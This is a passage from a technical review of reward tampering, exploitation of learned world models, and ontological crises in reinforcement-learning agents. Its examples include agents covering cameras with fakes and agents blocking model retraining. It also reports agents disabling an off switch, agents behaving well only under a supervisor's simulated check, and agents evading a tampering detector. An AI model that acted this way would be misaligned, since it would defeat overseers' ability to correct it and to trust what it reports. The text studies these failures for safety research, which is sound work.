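where $s_t$ includes the positions of the diamonds and $\theta_t$ describes how those positions show up in the observation. The designer expects $\theta_t$ to vary somewhat, for instance when the agent turns its head. The agent tampers with the input if it pushes $\theta_t$ outside the range the designer intended.

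When an agent holds a picture in front of the camera, it changes the relationship between the diamonds and the image. The relationship between the whole state of the world and the image stays the same, because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. A definition of tampering therefore has to mention the features that matter for the task, in this case the diamonds. A rough test is whether moving the diamond a moment earlier would have changed the image. It would have with a clear lens, but not with the picture in the way.

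Whether an act counts as tampering can therefore depend on the task. For example, a robot that checks prints for defects isn't tampering when it holds pictures up to its camera, because that is part of its job.

The definition is also hard to apply to an agent's behaviour. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) say in *REALab* that they have no principled way to tell an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to keep the feedback mechanism working. For example, a robot with a dirty lens might have smeared it deliberately or just never cleaned it. They recommend measuring how far the feedback departs from its true value, and comparing that gap and the agent's performance with a baseline agent's.

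An agent that keeps its present reward function can still cover the camera lens, as in the example of the agent guarding the diamond overnight. It can apply that function to any input it imagines, but it cannot use its present camera to observe an imagined room in the same way.

### Reading the incentive from a diagram

Everitt and colleagues draw each problem as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark the agent's decisions and its rewards. An agent can influence only what lies downstream of its decisions, and it gains only from influencing what lies upstream of a reward. It can therefore have a reason to control a variable only if the variable lies on a path from one of its actions to a reward. The grid has two such paths:

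$$a_1 \to s_2 \to o_2 \to r_2 \qquad\qquad a_1 \to \theta_2 \to o_2 \to r_2$$

On the left of the diagram, the agent moves a diamond, the diamond appears in the view, and the reward goes up. On the right, the agent puts a fake on the lens and gets the same result without moving a diamond. The diagram shows that an agent can have an incentive to tamper, but whether tampering is worthwhile depends on the size of the rewards.

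The observation also affects reward through the agent's next action, $o_2 \to a_2 \to r_3$. Because the agent and the reward function use the same observation, each fake diamond hides something the agent might need to see, which weakens the incentive to tamper. For example, an agent that still has to find the goal area might place only three fakes and leave one tile uncovered.

The restraint disappears if the reward function has its own sensor. For example, a warehouse robot could cover the ceiling camera used to compute its reward and still steer by its own cameras.

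### Reward from the whole history

One remedy is to give the reward function the full history of actions and observations instead of only the latest observation. The function can then check whether the agent has followed a particular deterministic policy so far. If such a policy reliably does the task, the designer can reward the agent only while it follows that policy. In the gridworld, the agent would earn reward by moving up, moving right and then stopping, which pushes the diamond into the goal area.

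This shows that a suitable reward function exists, but it isn't much use, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A designer who already knew the right moves could program them directly. A reward function is meant to recognise success, so that the agent can search for good ways to achieve it.

A designer who knew how the grid worked could do better without dictating the moves. The reward function could infer the agent's path from the record, count its visits to the two marked tiles, and ignore the fake diamonds. But the designer would have to know every way of tampering and how each one appears in the record. This is easy in the grid because the two tiles are the only means of tampering, but it would be hard for a robot that could tamper using anything within reach.

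Even a reward function with a perfect record can't penalize an agent that replaces it, so Everitt and colleagues suggest combining this remedy with a method that protects the reward function.

### Reward from the agent's beliefs

The other remedy follows Hibbard's proposal and gives the reward function the agent's belief state as its input. At time $t$ the agent compares plans by

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(b_i) \;\middle|\; b_t, \pi\right]$$

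where the present model generates the predicted belief states $b_i$. The observations affect the reward only by informing those beliefs.

The agent begins with a clear view of the grid and can see where the diamond is. If it then adds fakes, a good model can keep track of both the fakes and the real diamond. A model trained to predict observations needs to track the real diamond because the agent can clear its view by attempting a fifth fake, and the diamond may then come back into sight.

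The rule about the fifth fake matters because it makes the real diamond's position useful for prediction. If the fakes were permanent and already covered all four tiles, every future view would show four diamonds, and the model could predict perfectly without knowing where the real one was. Training would then give the model no incentive to include that position in its belief state. Everitt and colleagues state more generally that training a model to predict gives it no incentive to represent progress on the task unless some possible future observation would reveal that progress.

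The reward function can partly make up for this by giving reward only when success is clear, which gives the agent a reason to make success visible. A belief state holds no more information than the history that produced it, so a reward based on history could capture any task that a reward based on beliefs can. The advantage of using beliefs is that the agent has already condensed a long history into what it needs for planning.

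### When the same vector means the opposite

A belief state is a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the model that produced it. Suppose the world is in state 1 or state 2, and the agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1. One model might represent this belief as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). Everitt and colleagues point out that a fixed reward function would encourage opposite behaviour under the two models in the same environment.

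For example, let state 1 mean that the diamond is in the goal area, and let the reward be the first number in the list.

| What the agent believes | Old model's list | Reward | New model's list | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is probably in the goal area | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 |
| The diamond is probably elsewhere | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 |

Under the new model, the agent gets more reward by keeping the diamond out of the goal area. It isn't deluded, and its beliefs may be just as accurate as before. The agent could cause this by tampering with its model, but so could further training, because training to predict observations doesn't require the numbers to stay in the same order.

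Faced with such a change, an agent that plans ahead can either expect its later self to act on the new model or plan as if the present model would guide all its later actions. Everitt and colleagues call the first kind of agent "TI-considering" and the second "TI-ignoring". TI stands for time-inconsistency, meaning that the agent's preferred plan changes over time.

Suppose engineers plan to retrain the model overnight and the agent could stop them for a penalty of 0.05. It expects a reward of 0.9 if the old model stays in place. With the new model, it would work against the original task, leaving only a 0.1 chance of the diamond being in the goal area.

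| How the agent plans | Value of blocking the update | Value of allowing it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the change into account | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Ignores the change | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Like the realistic chess agent, the first agent judges its successor's actions by its own present standard, so it has a reason to block the update. The engineers could remove that reason by changing the reward function at the same time to read the second number instead of the first. This would require knowing how the new model represents the diamond.

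The second agent lets the engineers proceed, but its estimate of 0.90 is wrong. If the reward function stays the same, the retrained agent will still keep the diamond out of the goal area. Ignoring the change only removes the agent's reason to interfere, and people must still make sure the reward function matches the new model.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found a similar divide among trained agents when something overrode their actions. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action, updates each estimate as if the agent could freely choose its best next action, and therefore learns to ignore overrides. A method they call Empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent actually carried out, so it learns to avoid situations where overrides will lower its reward.

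In one grid, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled the off switch. Empirical Sarsa learned to disable the switch, and Q-learning left it alone. In another grid, drinking whisky gave a small reward but often made later moves random. Q-learning drank the whisky, and Empirical Sarsa avoided it. These results concern overridden actions, not changes to a predictive model, but they illustrate the trade-off. An agent that ignores changes will accept a correction but won't protect itself from damage.

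### When the reward function misreads a belief

Even if the model never changes, the reward function may assign the wrong rewards to its beliefs. Suppose the belief state contains three probabilities: that the diamond is in the goal area, that it is on open floor, and that it is wedged in a corner. The designer trains a reward function on examples in which the diamond was never in a corner. The correct reward in these examples equals 1 minus the probability that the diamond is on open floor, so the function learns that rule.

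| Plan | Resulting belief | Reward the function gives | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the diamond towards the goal area | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wedge it in the corner | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 0 |

The agent wedges the diamond in the corner. Its belief about the diamond's location is exactly right, and it hasn't tampered with its camera or its model. The mistake is in how the reward function computes reward from that belief, so a better view of the room wouldn't help.

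Everitt and colleagues argue that such errors are fixable in principle. If the agent has no reason to alter its model, each belief state keeps the same meaning, so people can study what it means and correct the reward function. But *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* warns that it may be very hard to write a good utility function by hand over belief states as opaque as a neural network's.

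### What the argument assumes

Everitt and colleagues claim that an agent with belief-based rewards has no reason to influence its model if it ignores changes to that model. They assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning that the model and its beliefs affect the world only through the agent's actions.

An agent's model is not private if other people or machines inspect it and respond to what they find. Suppose operators shut down any robot whose model contains a plan to cover the ceiling camera. The model's contents then affect what happens to the robot, so the robot has a reason to control what the operators find there.

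Langlois and Everitt observed something like this when a supervisor ran an agent's policy in a simulation and stopped the agent from acting in reality if it exploited a flaw in the simulated task. Agents trained with evolution strategies, which select for total reward, learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. They did so in all 100 training runs. Agents trained with Q-learning exploited the flaw in both places, so the supervisor kept catching them.

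The agent must also not treat a future change to its model as evidence about the world. Otherwise it might provoke an update just to learn from it. For example, if engineers retrained the model whenever a new kind of rock arrived, the agent could infer from the retraining that one had arrived. Everitt and colleagues say that designers can build agents to assume that their later versions won't use this information.

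The requirement for a fixed reward function is easier to relax, because the agent can also judge its plans by its current reward function. But none of this ensures that the function rewards the right thing. Everitt and colleagues leave that problem open, along with side effects and goals that don't come from reward. They also leave it to experiments to show whether history-based or belief-based rewards are easier to train, and whether training can encourage an agent to keep its beliefs transparent.

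### Tests in trained agents

Later experiments have tested parts of these designs and some alternatives, but none gave agents rewards computed from their own learned belief states. For such tests, Kumar and colleagues built *REALab*, a three-dimensional world in which an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the agent's feedback, which the agent can change by moving a block. Kumar and colleagues left tests of most proposed remedies to future work.

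In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used this world to test a different remedy. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true reward of 1.0, compared with 14.8 for an agent trained on true rewards that it couldn't alter. In their method, the agent picks two actions independently at each step. It carries out one and receives a score for the other, which reflects how good that action would be in the long run.

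If the action the agent carries out moves a block and adds 50 to the score, the bonus goes to whichever action the agent happened to ask about. Over many steps the bonus favours no action, so training doesn't reinforce tampering. One version tampered in 6% of episodes, the same rate as the agent trained on true rewards, and earned 13.7. Another tampered in 12% and earned 11.9.

The guarantee behind the method covers only tampering that adds the same amount to every score. If tampering replaced every score with the same number, the agent would learn nothing from the scores. The scores also came from a network already trained on true rewards, whereas a real system would need a person who could judge actions well.

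Uesato and colleagues also trained a neural network to detect tampering and penalised the agent when the network flagged it. The detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent had not trained against it. An agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered in 84% of episodes. A network trained to read an agent's beliefs might fail in the same way. It could be accurate on the beliefs in its training data but wrong about those the agent seeks out because they bring reward.

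A later gridworld, in *MONA* (2025), is closer to the example of a picture placed in front of a camera lens. A camera watches a hole, and the designer wants the agent to push exactly one box into it. The agent can block the camera with a box and then push in all of them, collecting a reward for each. *MONA* proposes having the agent optimise only its immediate outcome, while an overseer's approval accounts for later consequences.

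In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested the idea of judging changes to an agent by its present goals, which they say earlier work had not evaluated in practice. Whenever an experience brings an unexpected reward, their method trains two copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It scores both copies by the agent's present estimate of reward and keeps the experience only if learning from it doesn't lower the score. The agent must start with some experience free of tampering, or the method does no better than ordinary training.

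One of their seven tasks closely resembles the fake diamonds. The agent waters tomatoes, but a bucket on the grid makes every tile look like a watered tomato. The method prevented the agent from exploiting the bucket only when the researchers supplied a model that tracked the real tomatoes. Opryshko and colleagues compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where they physically are. The result supports judging plans by beliefs about the real tomatoes, but it doesn't show that an agent would learn such beliefs by itself. (They also used a rocks-and-diamonds grid, but in that version a switch changed the reward for rocks, and there were no fakes on the lens.)

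They also tried a simpler method, in which the agent kept learning but took its rewards from a frozen copy of its early reward model. This matched an agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. But in one of ten runs with a simulated walking robot, the robot found errors in the frozen model. The predicted reward rose far above what the robot could really have earned, while its performance collapsed. The frozen model took the robot's state and action as input rather than a belief state, but the failure was the same as with the diamond in the corner.

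## An agent trained inside its own model of a video game

The walking robot raised its predicted reward by finding errors in a learned reward model. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) found that a learned model of the world can have the same kind of errors. They trained an agent to play part of the video game Doom entirely inside a neural network's predictions of the game. In some versions, the agent scored almost perfectly in the predicted game but did worse in the real game than an agent that acted at random.

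### Three parts and a room full of fireballs

In the Doom level, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the agent moves left and right to dodge them. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

The agent has three parts:

1. An image compressor turns each frame of the game into a list of 64 numbers, $z_t$.
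2. A recurrent network, the predictor, carries a hidden state $h_t$ forward from step to step. It takes the compressed frame, the agent's action and the hidden state, and gives probabilities for the next compressed frame and for the agent's death.
3. A controller chooses the action by multiplying $z_t$ and $h_t$ by a table of weights, $a_t = W_c\,[z_t\; h_t]$. It has 1,088 weights, against about 1.7 million in the predictor.

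Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained the compressor and the predictor on them. They then replaced the game with the predictor. At each step they sampled the next frame from the predictor's probabilities, passed it to the controller, and fed the controller's action back in, continuing until the predictor's output indicated a death. An evolutionary algorithm tried many sets of controller weights to find those that kept the agent alive longest. The search therefore maximised a predicted score, which makes it a practical case of the present-model goal $V_{\text{model}}$.

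### Scores inside and outside the model

A setting called temperature, $\tau$, controls how much randomness goes into each draw. Suppose the predictor gives a monster a 10% chance of firing. The usual formula raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales:

$$p_\tau(\text{fire}) = \frac{0.1^{1/\tau}}{0.1^{1/\tau} + 0.9^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1 the chance stays at 10%. At 1.15 it rises to about 13%, and at 0.1 it drops to less than one in a billion.

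Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |
| Best on the public leaderboard | – | 820 |

The controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 beat the leaderboard without any practice in the real game, so learning inside a model can work very well. But a designer who saw only the middle column would have picked 0.10, which gave the worst real score. Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find out which temperature was best.

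### Monsters that never fire

The table mixes two failures. One is simply a bad model. At a temperature of 0.1, the predicted monsters don't fire whatever the agent does, so almost any controller gets a perfect score and learns nothing from training.

The other failure depended on the search. In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting at all during some of the predicted games. When a fireball began to form, the controller made it disappear by moving in a certain way, which doesn't work in the real game.

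The controller could do this more easily because it read the predictor's hidden state. In the real game, that state is only the agent's memory, and the game program determines whether a monster fires. Inside the model, the probabilities for the next frame are computed from the hidden state, so the controller could read the numbers that would determine whether a fireball appeared, and its action helped change them. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory instead of only the screen. The evolutionary algorithm could find such controllers without any understanding of the predictor, by keeping those whose responses to the hidden state happened to prevent fireballs.

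Randomness makes such a trick less reliable, because the trick needs a particular sequence of predictions. A ten-step trick works about 90% of the time if each step goes as required with probability 0.99, but only about 11% of the time if that probability is 0.8. Too much randomness, however, makes the predicted game so hard that the controller learns little, as the score at 1.30 suggests.

### How this differs from the delusion box

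Training evaluated every candidate with the current model, as the agent guarding the diamond did, but this model contained errors. The predictor's output correctly showed that the agent was alive in the predicted game, but the prediction was wrong. Unlike the belief about the diamond in the corner, this one wasn't misread. The controller also didn't alter a frame, a sensor or a record of its score.

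A perfect model of Doom would have fixed this agent's failure, because the best controller inside the model would also have been the best one in the game. The same repair doesn't work for an agent that uses a delusion box. That agent may already have a perfect model, and if its model is imperfect, improving it only helps the agent find the box.

One might expect the errors of a fairly good model to cancel out. They don't, because the search favours policies whose errors are flattering. Let $e(\pi)$ be the amount by which the model overestimates policy $\pi$:

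$$V_{\text{model}}(\pi) = V_{\text{world}}(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

Suppose every policy would really survive 200 steps, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. The highest predicted score among ten policies will average about 354, and among 1,000 policies about 524. Searching more policies makes the winning prediction more wrong on average, even though the model isn't biased for or against any policy.

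*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that if the agent can vary its policy continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. This holds even among policies that are already close to the best. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a pair of policies, and the difference in value may be tiny.

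The paper therefore also works out how far ahead an agent can plan without a serious misranking. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities, measured as the total probability it puts in the wrong place. The model and the environment can't disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in each direction as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

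The left side is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. For $\varepsilon = 1$, the right side simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A model with a 1% error is then safe for 11 steps, and looking 100 steps ahead requires an error of about 0.01%. The result covers finite worlds in which the agent sees the whole state, so it doesn't apply directly to Doom.

Short plans seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that plans a short way ahead and replans at every step. On the Acrobot Swingup task, its predicted returns stayed close to its actual returns. Such an agent can't account for anything beyond its short horizon unless something else estimates the value of what follows.

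### More real data

For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed playing the real game with the current controller, adding the recordings to the training data, retraining the predictor and the controller, and repeating these steps. The recordings have to come from the current controller because, as the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes, a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed controller visits.

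In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy only inside a learned model of a battle game between two teams of five heroes. The policy trained for 1,400 steps at a time and was tested in the real game after every update. Before the final repairs, it would climb to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fall to between zero and eight within four to six updates. During the collapse, the reward inside the model correlated with real wins at only 0.23. The model gave too much reward for gaining experience safely, and the reward included a penalty for dying, so the policy was learning to stop fighting.

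The model predicted the right number of destroyed towers on its original training games, but 1.79 times the real number on the final policy's games. Retraining it on the policy's newest games reduced this ratio to 1.16. To measure the effect of retraining, Kieto took a policy that won 53% of its games and trained it further in each model. Its win rate fell to 49.0% with the old model and rose to 58.2% with the retrained one.

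The best version won 70.2% of its real games, up from 33.7% before the loop. Kieto had also removed the penalty for dying and kept the policy close to the version with the best real results so far. The policy won all these games from one side of the map and none from the other. The game's built-in opponent also won no games from that other side when it played against itself.

More data corrects the errors that the policy has already run into, but the next update may lead it to new ones, and some errors survive retraining. In Kieto's retrained model, heroes still died less than half as often as in the real game, and the policy lost 3.3 heroes for every one it killed. The project also used about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions of the policy, and a robot or self-driving car can't make mistakes on that scale.

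*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking people to correct the model instead. A person sees two predicted sequences and picks the more realistic one. The question has to be about realism. If the model lets an agent walk through maze walls, a person asked which route is better might choose the one through the wall because it is shorter. After 1,600 comparisons, focused on the transitions where the model was least certain, accuracy on ten-by-ten mazes rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. In these experiments, a program with access to the true rules made the comparisons in place of people. The experiments measured prediction errors but did not test whether a policy could still exploit the repaired model. People would also miss errors that look realistic, such as a monster that fires slightly too rarely.

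### Penalties for uncertainty and models that must agree

*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018) reported that policies often exploit regions where the model has little training data, and proposed using several models. Each starts from different random weights, so their predictions should be similar where data is plentiful and different where it is scarce. Their disagreement can serve as an estimate of uncertainty, $u$.

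A method called MOPO subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the predicted reward, and another, MOReL, ends the predicted sequence in a heavily penalised state once the agent leaves familiar territory. In MOPO's case the agent maximises

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose three models of Doom give a move survival chances of 0.99, 0.6 and 0.2. The disagreement is large, and the penalty discourages the move. If all three models wrongly give it 0.99, the disagreement is zero and the penalty disappears. Like Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, this one may also miss good actions because they are unfamiliar.

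Models that learn from the same data can easily share an error. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three predictors for a simulated task in which a pusher moves a block, then made the floor slippery. The error in the block's predicted position grew to 2.79 times its usual size, while disagreement among the predictors fell by 23%. Changing the lighting, which had no effect on the block, raised disagreement by 13%.

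The predictors were ignoring how the block had moved between frames. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all signs of motion, the error hardly changed. The block's motion was the only evidence that the floor had become slippery, so the predictors had no grounds to disagree. Training more of them in the same way wouldn't have helped. Comparing each prediction with the frame that actually arrived did reveal the change, but this comparison is possible only after the robot has acted. (The experiment covered one task, and the error came from a change in the world, not from an agent that searched for it.)

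In the kind of model used by the Dreamer agents, disagreement can also fade during a long prediction. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) started 50-step predictions from unfamiliar states. Disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states, even as the predicted body positions drifted further from the true ones. The predictions were moving back towards situations common in the training data, where the agent appears to do well, and the models consistently overestimated reward. A penalty based on disagreement would have missed most of this, because disagreement fell as the error grew.

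### Agents trained in learned models today

DreamerV3 trains its policy on predicted sequences but keeps collecting new data from the real environment. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that, with its default settings, DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data. Every copy trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps in the game itself.

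An agent's success doesn't prove that its model is accurate. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five agents of this type, froze each agent's model, and trained a new policy from scratch inside it. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Real score of the original policy | Real score of the policy trained in the frozen model |
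|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

In the frozen models, the ball sometimes vanished or changed direction for no reason. Lu and colleagues suggest that the original agents could manage with such models because new data from the real game kept correcting them in the situations the policy was encountering. They tested this by freezing the models partway through training. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND then got worse, but Simulus didn't, so the explanation is incomplete at best. Each agent also had only one training run.

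These low scores don't by themselves show exploitation, since no agent can learn to return a ball that disappears. Better evidence comes from *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026), which compared predicted and real returns for DIAMOND's policy in 48 games of Pong. The model never underestimated the return, although some predictions should have been too low if its errors were equally likely to be too high or too low. In one game, the model predicted a point that the agent never won. Checking the model against the real game one step at a time didn't reveal the problem, because the false point arose only after the predicted game had drifted away from the real one.

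Dreamer 4 learns to play Minecraft without collecting new data from the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a model of the game on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, then trained the agent's policy entirely inside that model. In the real game, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes and found diamonds in 0.7%. No earlier agent had found diamonds after learning from recordings alone.

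Two design choices limit how far the policy can exploit the model. A penalty keeps the policy close to the behaviour it first learned by imitating people. Hafner and colleagues also trained the agent on extra examples of successful play, but kept these out of the predictive model's training so that its predictions wouldn't become too optimistic. A human player could complete 14 of 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model. This is a less demanding test than training a policy there, because a person trying to build a wall isn't looking for mistakes in the model. The model also retains less than ten seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change over time.

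*GroundedDream* (2026) found that two robot world models also systematically overestimated how often policies would succeed, especially weaker policies. A model trained mostly on successful demonstrations may predict success even when the robot fumbles. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) addressed this by letting a robot play with objects unsupervised for up to eight hours at a time, which produced many missed grasps, slips and collisions for the model to learn from. Further training policies inside the resulting model improved their success rates on the real robot by up to 65%.

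## The diamond maximiser: when the agent replaces its model

Retraining a model of Doom can correct its errors without disturbing the agent's goal, because every version still predicts whether the agent survives. But a better model may describe the world with different objects, and after this change of ontology, a goal written in the old terms may not refer to anything. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and argues that the agent can't plan towards its goal until it has resolved the crisis.

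### A goal written over atoms

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives the example of an agent with unlimited computing power whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal is deliberately easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. A designer who can't convey that to an agent probably can't convey anything as complicated as human welfare. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* lists other difficulties for such an agent, such as dealing with other agents that can predict it, but the ontology problem arises even when the agent is alone.

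Giving this goal to AIXI doesn't work. The designer knows what the output of AIXI's candidate programs means, because that output has to match the webcam data. But a program could represent the world internally in any format, and there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in that representation.

Suppose the designers restrict the agent to models they understand, and they know about atoms but not what atoms contain. In every model the agent can consider, the universe is a list of atoms. Each entry gives the atom's atomic number, which is 6 for carbon, and lists the atoms bound to it. The utility function counts the entries numbered 6 that are bound to exactly four others numbered 6. This works as long as the evidence fits a world of indivisible atoms. Then the agent sees experimental evidence that atoms have nuclei and electrons, which follow quantum mechanics.

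### Keeping the old model

An agent that can only consider lists of atoms has to explain the experiments in terms of atoms. According to Arbital, the simplest such explanation is an enormous computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. The goal now refers to diamonds outside that computer. In the agent's model, ordinary diamonds are only patterns in the simulation, so they don't count. The agent would give up making a million tonnes of ordinary diamond for a one-in-a-billion chance of adding a gram outside the simulation. It isn't obvious what such an agent would do in our world.

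Letting the agent believe in quantum physics doesn't help if the utility function stays as it was. Suppose the agent gives quantum physics a probability of 0.999 and the atomic explanation 0.001. The utility function finds no entries with number 6 in a quantum universe, so it returns 0 there. If $D(a)$ is the amount of diamond that action $a$ would produce in the atomic universes, the expected utility is

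$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid a] = 0.999 \times 0 + 0.001 \times D(a)$$

The first term is the same for every action, so the agent chooses as if quantum physics were false. In effect, it cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

### Letting the agent choose a translation

The agent could sensibly identify carbon atoms as nuclei with six protons and count those instead. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" but gives no formula for it.

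An agent that chooses its own translation can't rank the options with its old utility function, which gives every quantum universe the same score. If it ranks them by the score it will have after the change, it has the same reason to pick an easy goal as the hedonistic chess agent. For example, a translation that counted every proton as diamond would give it an enormous score without any work. One of Arbital's requirements for a solution is therefore that the agent treat the boundaries of its categories as a historical fact that its later decisions can't alter.

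An agent that honestly looked for the best translation would still have to settle cases the old goal never covered. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same chemical bonds. The question of whether it should count couldn't arise in a model without neutrons. Arbital compares this to asking how much chimpanzees matter, once people know that minds have parts and chimpanzees have some of them. More physics or neuroscience doesn't answer such a question, because the answer depends on what the goal was for. *implications of automated ontology identification* raises the related question of where information about human values would come from if a translation requires understanding them and the training data contains only answers to objective questions.

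The agent could ask its programmers, but it would also need a definition of "programmer". If that definition mentions carbon atoms, the agent may be unable to find any programmers in a universe of quantum fields.

This problem can also arise without new physics. A practical agent would model wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered a new particle. The reward function that read the first number in a belief state failed in this way when retraining swapped the two numbers.

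Arbital suggests restricting the agent to models written in a language that people can search. Designers could then write a program that identifies diamond by its structure, for example by looking for things that are each joined to four similar things in a tetrahedron, and run it again whenever the model changes. This extends Hibbard's idea of matching a description to a learned model. It works only if the designers can guess how future models will represent that structure.

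A commenter on Arbital's page objects that the problem is an artefact of the example, because writing a goal into a hand-built model of the world was never a promising approach. The commenter argues that an agent that had learned from its observations what "programmer" means could use the same method to learn what it means under a new physical theory. This is a good objection to the example of the agent with the list of atoms, but an agent that learns a concept from observations can still settle on the wrong cause of them, as in Cohen's example of the box and the camera. The commenter also accepts that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem.

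### Matching the old model to the new one

De Blanc proposes a way to calculate the translation for models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the probability that a state produces each observation. The agent keeps the same actions and sensors, so the two models share these even if their states are entirely different.

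The method looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each new state into a set of probabilities over the old states. The utility of a new state is then an average of the old utilities:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

To find $\phi$, de Blanc adds a second map, $\psi$, from the old states to the new ones. If the maps are good, the agent can predict the result of an action in the new model by translating its state into the old model, applying the action there, and translating the result back. This should give nearly the same answer as applying the action directly in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and matching states should produce matching observations.

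Let $T^x$ be the table of transition probabilities for action $x$, and $A$ the table of observation probabilities, with a subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new. The method minimises

$$\sum_x \left[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) \right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi)$$

(De Blanc's displayed formula has an extra factor in each of the last two terms, but his text describes this version.) $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. If an outcome is certain and the approximation gives it probability $q$, the divergence is $-\log q$.

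De Blanc tests this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers it has five.

A simple search program found several solutions from ten random starting points. In the best one, $\phi$ matches the new ends to the old ends, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle square has no counterpart, so $\phi$ maps it to the old second square with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as desired.

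### Where the answer is arbitrary

The original goal is an easy case, because both models contain a right end that looks and behaves the same. The same map gives less obvious results for goals that concern the squares in between:

| Goal in the old model | Left end | Square 2 | Middle | Square 4 | Right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right end is worth 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Square 2 is worth 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
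| Square 2 is worth 1, square 3 is worth −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | −1 | 0 |
| The same goal, with the mirror-image map | 0 | 1 | −0.007 | −1 | 0 |

In the second row, the agent achieves about half its goal by standing in the middle. That may be reasonable if the goal was to be near something, but not if the agent had to stand on a switch in square 2.

The last two rows show a tie. Both corridors are symmetrical, so flipping the solution from left to right gives another with the same total penalty. If the agent could reach only the middle square or the right end, it would choose the middle under one map and the end under the other. The difference in utility is tiny, but it decides what a maximiser does, and it depends only on which solution the search happened to find.

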